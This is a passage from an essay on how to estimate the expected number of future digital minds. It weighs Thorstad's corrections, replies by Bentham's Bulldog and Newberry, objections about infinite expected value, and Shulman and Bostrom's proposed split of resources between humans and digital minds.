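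The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that these corrections are too small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a civilisation can reduce its risk of extinction almost to zero, and a 10% chance that it survives long enough to do so. The expected number of lives is then at least 1% of the original total. For digital minds around the Sun, that would be 10^28, a thousand times more than at a constant risk of 1%. Newberry makes a similar point with an imaginary sceptic who gives a one in 10,000 chance to settling the Solar System, gives no chance to going further, and expects a trillionth of resources to go to digital minds. His simulation still gives the sceptic 10^28 expected lives. (Multiplying his central estimates gives only about 10^23. Rare high draws might explain the difference, though he doesn't say so.)

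The reply is right that uncertainty about the risk keeps the mean high. But nearly all the expected value comes from the possibility we know least about, the same weakness as with the mean of 1/C. Bentham's Bulldog also mentions a small chance that technology will allow 10^500 minds or infinitely many. If we accept that reasoning, estimates of C, η and the number of stars no longer matter, because possibilities outside known physics outweigh any difference they make. A commenter objects that once one action has infinite expected value, every action does, since each leaves some chance of the infinite outcome. Another finds it natural to expect larger payoffs to be less probable.

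Thorstad argues that if earlier estimates missed the three important considerations he found, they have probably missed others, and nobody knows which way those would move the answer. The total is also only part of what a decision needs. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* describes how its author first thought that digital minds might be a top priority, then came to think that the stakes could be enormous but that people may currently have little ability to influence them.

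A very rough total is enough for some decisions. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the most total welfare and thinks digital minds produce it far more efficiently, the third option is 99.99% as good as the second. It could still be very good for humans, because 0.01% of the Sun's output is about two billion times as much power as humanity uses today. Both points hold whether the Sun could support 10^22 digital minds or 10^29. Shulman and Bostrom say the harder problem is making sure that the larger group keeps to an agreement to share resources this way.
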